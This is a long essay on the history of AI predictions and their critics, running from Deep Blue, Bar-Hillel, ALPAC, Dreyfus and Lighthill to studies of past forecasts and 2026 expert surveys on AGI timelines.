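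Theorists found in the 1970s that the difficulty went far beyond chess. The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) cites the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge's view that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that avoids exponential growth in the worst case. This discouraged hopes of a single breakthrough. Researchers could still find methods that worked well in some cases and badly in others. The General Problem Solver, which depended on a good table of differences for each task, had been one such method.

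### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. It had 480 chips designed for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second. In the time an IBM 704 took to execute one instruction, Deep Blue could examine 5,000 positions. It used alpha–beta pruning, searched the most forcing lines of play much further than the others, and drew on a library of openings. Grandmasters helped its designers adjust how it scored positions.

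Deep Blue is good evidence that slow hardware had been a large part of the problem in chess. It did not bring general intelligence any closer, because almost everything that made it strong was specific to the game. Its chips generated chess moves, and its scores measured features of chess positions. The method also needs exact rules, a complete list of legal moves and an unmistakable test of success. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, Simon's example of an ill-structured problem, has none of these.

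Deep Blue showed that a program could play champion-level chess without the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, which the early researchers had hoped such a program would need.

### The box in the pen

Translation had no such rules to rely on. By 1954 a computer could look up words in a mechanical dictionary, and researchers solved many other problems quickly. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, recalled that many researchers felt a working system was close. But the problems they had solved were the simplest ones.

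Bar-Hillel (1960) explained the remaining difficulty in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. He used a short story about a boy named John, who looks for his toy box and is delighted to find it. The key sentence is "The box was in the pen."

To keep the example simple, Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. His argument then runs as follows:

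1. Anyone who knows English well takes the pen in the story to be a playpen.
2. Grammar and a dictionary do not settle the matter, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence.
3. The reader decides by knowing roughly how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
4. A programmer could add a special rule for this sentence, but the next example would defeat it.
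5. Nobody could give a machine all the facts it might need, because the number of facts that people know is, in a certain sense, infinite.

The first four steps are convincing. Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that they also apply well beyond translation, because a program needs knowledge from outside language just to work out what the sentence means. The last step is weaker. People have finite brains, and hardly anyone has memorised that a toy box does not fit into a fountain pen; they infer it from other things they know. A machine might also manage with a finite store of facts and a way of drawing conclusions from them, but somebody would still have to find out which facts to store and how to use them.

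Researchers tried for decades to write such knowledge down. According to a later column in Communications of the ACM, these efforts failed and progress came from statistics instead. In the 1970s a group at IBM began training speech recognition programs on large amounts of text. The programs learned which words tend to follow which, so they could guess what a speaker had probably said. Much of the text came from about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. In the late 1980s IBM applied similar methods to translation, also with great success.

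Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" in his story. Programs trained on enough text now handle such sentences routinely, although nobody has given them a table of the sizes of boxes and pens. His prediction that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" has held up much better.

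Hardware was a limit here too, but unlike in chess, a more powerful computer would have helped only if researchers had given up writing the rules by hand. IBM's text would have filled over 100 reels of tape on a 704, and hardly any text existed in electronic form in the 1950s. Even in 1984, when IBM's system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. Researchers in 1960 could not have used IBM's method even if they had thought of it.

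### The ALPAC report

The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had paid for research on machine translation for about ten years. In April 1964, at the request of the Foundation's director, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the results. Its chairman was John Pierce, the research director from Bell Laboratories who had refused to believe McCarthy and Minsky in 1961.

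The best-known finding in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Nelson (1967) quoted it in *Science*. Hutchins (1996) counts 34 pages and twenty appendices, and thinks some of the appendices, such as John Carroll's evaluation study, had as much impact as the report itself.

This finding depends on the committee's definition of machine translation, which covered only translation done by a machine from start to finish, with no human editing. It does not mean that computers were useless to translators or, as Bar-Hillel claimed, that the task was impossible. According to the translation company Pangeanic, the committee also found that human translation was cheaper than machine translation if more than 20 people were going to read a document, presumably because a bad translation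 slows down every reader. The committee saw human editing as the alternative, but admitted that it could not assess how difficult or expensive this would be. Bar-Hillel had been more hopeful in 1960, when he thought that high-quality commercial translation, with machines doing part of the work, was attainable in the near future.

Haigh writes that American funding for machine translation dried up after the ALPAC report. Pangeanic considers the report's impact somewhat exaggerated because research continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere. Nelson listed projects at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. The US Air Force kept using a translating machine until 1970, then replaced it with another. Some researchers had changed direction before the report appeared. Harvard's group, which had built the first mechanical dictionary, had dropped its work on Russian because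 its leader, Anthony Oettinger, no longer believed in high-quality, fully automatic translation. The report therefore probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the most ambitious critique of symbolic programs. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, which hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate its AI research (Brey, 2001). The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had such success distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

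His first premise is that the field succeeded early and then stagnated. He looked for this pattern in four areas and thought each difficulty pointed to something people can do that programs could not.

| Area | Early success | Later difficulty | Missing human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Programs played legal chess | In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves | Awareness of things at the fringe of attention |
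| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver (GPS) | In 1962 Newell admitted that most problems of organising such programs were unsolved to some extent | A sense of what is essential |
| Translation | Mechanical dictionaries | Choosing a word's meaning from its context | Tolerance of ambiguity |
| Pattern recognition | No simple one | Programs relied on people to choose the features to look for | All three |

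The premise of early success does not fit pattern recognition very well, since Dreyfus wrote that the field had no simple early success. It is more plausible for problem solving. Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not. Gelernter's own geometry program had received extravagant praise for a supposedly new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, in about the year 300.

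The second premise is that people do not work as the programs did. Dreyfus quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended before he started to calculate moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so he could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and every possible defender. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook without his attending to any of them. He called this fringe consciousness.

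Newell, Shaw and Simon gave GPS a way of planning in which it first ignored minor changes to a formula. To do this, they divided its twelve operators into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that telling the essential operators from the inessential ones was the part of the task that required insight, and that the programmers had done it themselves before the program started.

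His example of tolerance for ambiguity is the request "stand near me". It can mean pressing up against someone in a crowd, or standing a mile away if the speaker is a scientist at the nuclear laboratory in Los Alamos. The listener understands the request precisely enough for the occasion without having to define "near".

Dreyfus's third premise is that nobody had good evidence that people unconsciously search and calculate in all these cases, as a defender of the programs might claim. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of GPS with the remarks of a person solving the same logic problem, and noted five discrepancies. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS had no means of doing. Dreyfus thought Newell and Simon treated such discrepancies as details to fix later because they had assumed from the start that all thinking consists of separate, definite steps.

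So far the argument is about existing programs and people. Dreyfus conceded that it did not rule out a digital computer reaching the same results in its own way, and he added three further arguments to show that there was a limit.

The first difficulty is deciding which facts to consider. A machine might bet on horses quite well using their ages, jockeys and past performances, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But a race may depend on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod. The machine would never finish checking every such possibility, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

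The second is about relevance. A program needs another program to decide which facts matter, that program needs another, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they start from a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory and discover what they need while dealing with it.

The third is that a word's meaning depends on its context, and the meanings of the surrounding words depend on it in turn. A machine that has to settle each meaning exactly before going on to the next therefore cannot settle the first.

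Dreyfus concluded that computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems such as draughts and elementary logic. They could make little progress in complex formal systems such as chess and go, and none in everyday matters such as ordinary language. Significant progress in these harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and he thought existing research was probably close to its limit. In the meantime, he recommended that people and computers work together. He thought a chess player who found the interesting part of the board himself and let a machine work out the moves would be a formidable opponent.

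### The replies

Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), was almost as long as the original.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". In about 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him soundly. The newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI, printed the game with Dreyfus's 1965 sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of the sentence, but he had also said that the limit was near and that chess would need a different kind of computer. Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital one.

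Papert also found an error in Dreyfus's account of draughts. Dreyfus had explained the success of Samuel's program by saying that all possibilities in the game can be explored to a depth of as many as twenty moves. A player has about seven legal moves on average, so twenty turns would produce about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences, which would take 2,500 years to explore at a million a second. Papert assumed a cautious five moves per turn and still calculated that a single game would last centuries. Draughts also has a combinatorial explosion, though a slower one than chess, so this difference could not explain why draughts was programmable and chess was not.

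Papert replied to the story about the races that people miss things too. A bettor who has not heard about the jockey's quarrel also loses his bet. Dreyfus had shown that a machine would sometimes fail where some person succeeds, but this is true of every human being. Papert thought Dreyfus kept switching between ordinary intelligence, which AI researchers wanted to build, and an infallible kind that nobody has.

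Dreyfus also assumed that a machine with many facts must go through them one at a time. Papert pointed out that people can find a number in a telephone directory without reading the whole book because the names are in alphabetical order, and that programmers had much cleverer methods than alphabetical order. He also argued that the way thinking feels is a poor guide to how the brain does it and no guide to how a machine must do it. The sky, for example, looks smooth although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells.

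Papert responded to Dreyfus's claim that the field had stagnated by complaining that Dreyfus relied mainly on a collection of early papers and judged the field by small experiments on "puny" machines. Papert thought even a mildly intelligent robot would need to know about light, shadows, perspective and the stability of objects, which was perhaps more knowledge than one programmer could put into one computer. He thought the main barriers were a lack of money and talented people.

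Papert agreed with Dreyfus more than his tone suggests, since both believed that existing programs lacked most of what a person knows about the world. Papert thought enough programmers could supply this knowledge, while Dreyfus thought no digital computer could use it. Both were too confident. Researchers who tried to write everyday knowledge into programs made disappointing progress, even with far more money and memory. Later programs running on digital computers acquired a great deal of it by learning from text.

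### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus had a good case against the programs of his day, which worked only after a person had decided what was relevant. Newell was frank about the problems of organising such programs, and the designers of pattern-recognition programs admitted that people had to supply the features. According to Haigh's lecture slides, researchers paid more attention in the 1970s to how a program should represent knowledge, partly in response to criticism from Dreyfus, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and others.

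His case against digital computers in general depends on the premise that such a machine can use a piece of information only by examining it explicitly. This was already doubtful in 1965. When Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the 704, the answer depended on hundreds of small weights, none of which stood for a definite fact. Every step of the arithmetic was exact, but the program did not work through a list of facts about squares. A word's meaning and its context also depend on each other, but a program can handle this by starting with rough guesses for all the words and then revising them together.

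Dreyfus accepted that simulating the physics of a brain on a digital computer could in principle be an exception to his conclusion, but he replied that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. He overlooked programs that are neither lists of explicit rules nor simulations of brain chemistry, such as large neural networks. Such programs now run on digital computers and can translate between languages, recognise faces and beat the best go players.

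Chess contradicts Dreyfus in a different way. He was probably right that people do not play by examining millions of positions, and he noticed that programs without rules of thumb had always done at least as well as programs with them. Deep Blue supports both points. But he also wrote that only experiments could show how far speed would take a machine, and in chess speed was enough to beat the world champion.

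Mortimer Taube, an American librarian and information scientist, had attacked the field earlier, in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*. He argued that computers can only carry out formal procedures, whereas human thought, including translation, is not formal. His argument is weaker than Dreyfus's because he infers what machines can achieve directly from how people think, yet Samuel's program already played draughts well without playing as people do.

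### Lighthill and DARPA

In Britain the decisive criticism came from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. The Science Research Council published his report on AI in 1973. He gave the combinatorial explosion as one general reason for the field's disappointments. He supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding attempts to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

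Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important centre of AI in the country. If so, the report is poor evidence of how an impartial reader would have judged the field. Its scientific argument may still be right, because combinatorial explosion is a real obstacle whatever the Council's motives. The historian Jon Agar, whose study Haigh draws on, thinks AI researchers had made themselves vulnerable by blurring the difference between narrow achievements and general intelligence in order to make large promises. In his view, a critic only had to question the connection between the two.

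American AI depended on a single sponsor even more than British AI did. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA chose groups it knew, held no formal competition and did not insist on particular results. AI had few other sponsors because it needed expensive computers and had produced almost nothing companies could sell.

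Haigh dates the change to 1973, when Congress prohibited ARPA from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. The Mansfield Amendment had already imposed a similar condition on military research in the budget for 1970. ARPA added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and responsibility for basic research moved increasingly to the National Science Foundation. Congress acted out of concern about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, not because of a judgment about AI. But the new rule made it harder for laboratories that had promised a thinking machine at some unknown date to justify their grants.

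### The dispute over a first AI winter

Many accounts combine these events into a single story, in which Lighthill's report caused funding and interest to collapse from 1974 to 1980. For example, Chauvet (2018) writes in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that the report started "what is sometimes referred to as the 'AI Winter'". His dates should be treated with some care, since he also places Dreyfus's critique in 1958.

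Haigh argues that no such winter happened. He thinks the story comes more from online summaries than from historical research, and he is unsure whether an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused an international collapse. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's AI group. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when one in eleven ACM members belonged to it. The ACM grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. Haigh adds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age.

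These figures are hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest. They are weaker evidence about funding, because joining a special interest group costs little and many of the new members may have had no grant to lose. A phrase can also become more common in books because people are criticising it. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered, and suggests that the period is remembered as bleak because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

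Both sides can therefore be partly right. "Winter" is a reasonable word for what happened in Edinburgh, where Michie's laboratory lost support after 1973, but it is misleading for the field as a whole. US funding for machine translation fell after 1966, and the best-known American groups had to accept stricter conditions, but the number of people interested in AI nearly tripled in five years.

The later AI winter is much less in doubt. In the 1980s governments and companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The boom collapsed, and the slump that followed lasted two decades, according to another column in Communications of the ACM. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999, two years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

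## What the failed forecasts show about forecasting AI

Many people take the failures of the 1950s and 1960s as a reason to distrust every forecast of human-level machine intelligence. Muehlhauser had met this view, and he reviewed the old forecasts partly to find out whether it was right. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts of the 1950s and 1960s were confident that human-level machines would come soon.
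2. They were wrong.
3. Today's experts are in the same position.
4. People should therefore give little weight to what today's experts predict.

Some people conclude from the failed forecasts that human-level machines must still be a long way off, but this follows only if experts always err in the same direction. If experts can't tell when something will happen, their forecasts may be too late as easily as too early.

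### Who was confident and who was wrong

Simon, Minsky and Good were confident, but most of their colleagues published no date, and the most common answer in the 1972 survey was more than 50 years. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He made these guesses knowing that the optimists had been wrong, so he may overestimate how well he would have judged their forecasts at the time.

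People in the 1960s also had less reason to distrust experts. Governments paid for long-range forecasting, and the RAND Corporation had invented the Delphi method, which collects experts' estimates over several rounds. Studies showing how poorly experts forecast, such as the one Philip Tetlock published in 2005, did not yet exist.

The second premise is true of nearly all the dated forecasts of human-level machines, but the record is one-sided. Until such a machine exists, a forecast of its arrival can fail only by being too early. A 1960 prediction of 2150 may be wrong by a century, but nobody can yet count it as a failure. A list of failed forecasts will therefore contain only optimistic ones, whatever experts in general believed, so it can't show that experts always err on the early side.

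Pessimists also made mistakes, though about what machines could do rather than about dates. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen" in his story, Minsky and Papert judged networks with more layers to be sterile, and Dreyfus expected chess to need a different kind of computer. An assessment of the experts' reliability should include these mistakes as well as Simon's forecast.

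Researchers also learned from the early failures. According to Muehlhauser, most of them had become wary of optimistic predictions by the mid-1970s. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level machines made from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computer power to an estimate of the brain's computing power. At a panel discussion in 1984, AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high.

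Chauvet nevertheless sees the same pattern of success, criticism and unexpected difficulty every 30 years, in 1958, 1988 and 2018. The regular spacing depends on his misdating of Dreyfus's critique, and three occurrences would be too few to establish a cycle in any case.

### Errors in the reasoning

Mitchell blames overconfident forecasts on errors that she thinks AI researchers still make. If she is right, today's experts share an important weakness with those of the 1960s.

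One error is the first-step fallacy, Bar-Hillel's term for treating success at a narrow task as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Simon made this error in his 1957 talk, where he announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected their abilities to grow until they covered the whole range of human problems. Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

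The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon assumes what it should prove. Trees have a limited height, but in 1957 nobody knew how far search programs would get. In chess, they went on to beat the world champion. Simon wrongly assumed that similar progress would let programs solve every other kind of problem, when he had no way to measure how far they were from doing so.

A second error is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had a billion years to perfect seeing and moving but far less time to develop deliberate reasoning. People don't notice how complicated seeing is because they do it so well.

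*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) identifies an unstated assumption behind the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, that tasks people find easy would also be easy for computers. Computers could already do complicated mathematics that had once required very able people, so McCarthy and his colleagues had no obvious reason to suspect that ordinary English would be much harder. Armstrong and his co-authors admit that reading assumptions into a text is somewhat subjective. But the results of the 1960s fit their reading, since Tom Evans's program solved analogies from intelligence tests while the robot Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor.

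Forecasters can learn from Moravec's observation not to judge how hard a task is for machines by how much effort it takes humans, but they still need another way to judge it. Difficulty depends on the method as well as the task. Mitchell lists translation among the tasks that have turned out to be relatively easy for machines, yet programmers in the 1960s failed to automate it.

The third error comes from describing programs in words that imply human thought. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested that programmers call it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood anything. Rosenblatt made a similar mistake in 1958 when he claimed that a perceptron "will form its own concepts", since his simulation had only sorted two clearly different kinds of stimulus.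 Fewer readers would have seen the beginnings of a mind in this if he had called it "consistent responses".

Mitchell adds a fourth error, the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and does not need a body. This is better described as a disputed theory of the mind than as a plain mistake, since programs without bodies now converse and translate well.

These errors can explain why someone was too confident, but they do not show that the conclusion was false. People do seem to have kept making them after the 1960s. Mitchell begins her essay with the self-driving cars that newspapers and car makers had promised for 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year, but it did not. But Musk was selling cars, so his promise is weaker evidence about how researchers reason.

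### Studies of past forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from the literature. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if there was one, and the median answer if the forecast combined several experts' opinions. By this rule, the answers of all 67 people in the 1972 survey would count as one forecast, the same as a single journalist's prediction.

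The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and even without those later than 2100 they had a standard deviation of 26 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about forecasters. The first, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, fit the data poorly. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. The second theory, that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, fit better, since 34 of the 95 forecasts put it 16 to 25 years in the future.

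Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical forecasts, was the result of a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how the forecaster had reached the forecast, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 forecasts had this entry, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. They agreed that they had misread the column.

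The "experts" therefore included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, while several AI researchers who had given reasons for their forecasts counted as non-experts. I. J. Good and four others counted as both experts and non-experts. Grace and her colleagues had sorted the forecasters into four groups by the work they did, and Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group had placed human-level AI.

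| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the groups look different, and the people trying to build a general intelligence expected it soonest. We can't tell from the percentages whether they knew more than the others or chose this work because they were optimists.

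Armstrong and colleagues repeated the faulty comparison in 2014, two years before Grace found the mistake, and people may still cite either paper for that comparison. The wide spread of dates and the cluster at 16 to 25 years do not depend on the comparison. But the cluster does not necessarily mean that forecasters were biased, because someone who thinks AI is twenty years away has more reason to publish a forecast than someone who thinks it is two hundred years away.

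Armstrong and Sotala also found the cluster among the 15 forecasts that had already failed, and suggested that recent forecasts might suffer from the same biases. This comparison is weak because a forecast could have failed only if its date had passed by 2012, which excluded nearly all long-range forecasts from the failed group.

Their better argument did not depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expert judgement, including work by the psychologist James Shanteau, has found that experts do well at tasks that recur, can be broken into parts and give quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone predicting human-level AI has never seen such a machine arrive and may die before the predicted date.

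Armstrong and Sotala also separated work that needs only effort from work that needs a new idea. Managers can estimate how long a large project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. In the early 1960s Minsky thought AI was held back by a lack of effort and computing power. If he had been right, predicting a date would have been reasonable. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI needed new ideas from scientists like Einstein. McCarthy's view was closer to the truth for the perceptron, since nobody could have said in 1960 when someone would learn how to train its inner layers.

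Armstrong and his colleagues (2014) also compare the Dartmouth proposal with Dreyfus's critique. The Dartmouth group were leading experts who had built machines and divided their problem sensibly into parts, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in AI. By the usual standards, the Dartmouth group should have been the better forecasters, but Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that Dreyfus was. The example is a reason to be wary of relying on credentials. It doesn't show that outsiders forecast better than experts, because Armstrong and his colleagues chose both cases for their fame, and Dreyfus's larger conclusion about digital computers has not held up.

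Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts. They are not an independent check on the earlier studies because, as Coefficient Giving explains, they came from a cleaned-up version of the same MIRI collection. He divided them into four groups:

- 5 by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971
- 18 by a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s
- 23 from interviews that one writer, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012
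- about 19 others (Muehlhauser gives 29, but the groups would then add up to 75)

The collection's compilers moved in the same circles as the futurists, and MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser thinks compilers with other contacts, such as in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection.

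Five forecasts are far too few to measure how often the early scientists were wrong, and these five weren't chosen at random. They survive partly because they were bold, and several came from people who influenced one another. In a random sample, five failures out of five would be fairly good evidence that more than half of all the early scientists' forecasts were too early, because if only half were, this would happen just once in 32 times. These five can show that eminent researchers may be wrong by decades about their own field, but not how often this happens or by how much one should correct a forecast made today.

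### The later success of neural networks

Multilayer networks now do much of what the publicity of 1958 promised, such as reading handwriting, responding to speech and translating. Mitchell credits deep neural networks with all the major AI advances of the 2010s, including speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition. In a January 1957 report, which Chauvet quotes, Rosenblatt also expected perceptrons to form concepts and collate military intelligence. The *New York Times* had also mentioned walking, reproduction and consciousness. Robots can walk, but nobody has established that any machine is conscious.

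Rosenblatt was right that machines should learn from examples and store what they learn in many small weights instead of explicit rules. He also saw that three layers were not enough. For most of the 1970s, his approach looked like the losing one, and anyone who judged it by the perceptron's failure would have wrongly rejected it.

Rosenblatt was only partly right. His simple perceptron learned only the last set of weights, whereas modern networks learn the weights in every layer. Modern networks also differ greatly from brains, so their success at translation is not good evidence for his theory of memory. Some of the symbolic camp's ideas also proved useful. The program that beat the best go players combined trained networks with a search through possible moves.

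None of this shows that any of the predicted dates was right. Even someone in 1958 who knew for certain that networks would one day translate well would, to say when, also have had to predict when somebody would find a practical way to train inner layers, when people would put vast amounts of text and pictures on the web, and when fast parallel chips would become available. Mitchell thinks that such data and chips, along with better training methods, allowed deep networks to succeed from about 2010. That was more than fifty years after the Navy's demonstration and more than thirty after Good's guess of 1978.

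Shannon was right in 1963 to expect little from artificial nerve nets for the next ten or twenty years, and Rosenblatt was right about the direction. People who disagree about whether an idea will eventually work can easily think they only disagree about when it will work.

### The evidence in 2026

A forecaster in 1960 had only a few demonstrations to work from, such as the Logic Theorist's proofs, the perceptron's letter recognition and Samuel's checkers program. These results had no common scale, so nobody could use them to measure how fast the field was progressing.

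Forecasters now have measurements over time. The research organisation METR estimates the longest software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which experts predicted this figure for the end of the year. At an 80% success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

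These experts therefore began to learn within weeks how accurate their forecast was, and it looked too cautious. Simon had to wait ten years to find out whether his chess prediction was right. Quick results make short-term forecasts more like the tasks that experts do well, so the third premise, that today's experts are in the same position, is false in this respect.

The measurements are much less useful for predicting when human-level machines will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who expect rapid progress, admit that nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace human programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain twice, to 2, would make them three times as fast. This method still requires a guess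 about how large the speed-up must be before AI can replace programmers.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives another reason for caution. Two people can agree about how quickly test scores will rise and still disagree by decades about when machines will reach human level, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of the distance left. Forecasters who extrapolate from a graph of test scores can therefore still commit the first-step fallacy, although the graph at least shows whether progress is continuing.

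Large surveys have also replaced the opinions of a few famous people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual modern term for a machine of roughly human ability. To meet the survey's high standard, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median date of 2047.

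As with Good's guess of 1959, the estimate has to account for its condition. If human-level machine intelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%.

AI Impacts, a research group, published a much larger survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, 1,580 researchers estimated when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

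The latest estimate was 18 years ahead, within the suspicious range of 16 to 25 years. But if forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, the predicted date would keep getting later, as Good's did between 1962 and 1970. Here it became 19 years earlier over eight years. Researchers may have been responding to real progress, or they may have been carried away by recent successes, as Simon was in 1957.

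The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Researchers estimated that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their estimate for every task. The two questions are so similar that this gap suggests many respondents had no settled view. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI.

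Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% said that AGI, which the poll defined less strictly than the Forecasting Research Institute had, already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years. The poll is small, and it is unclear how well it represents the field. But 52% of the respondents also said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, forecasters still face much of the difficulty that made the 1960s predictions fail, because nobody can use measured trends to predict when somebody will have a new idea.
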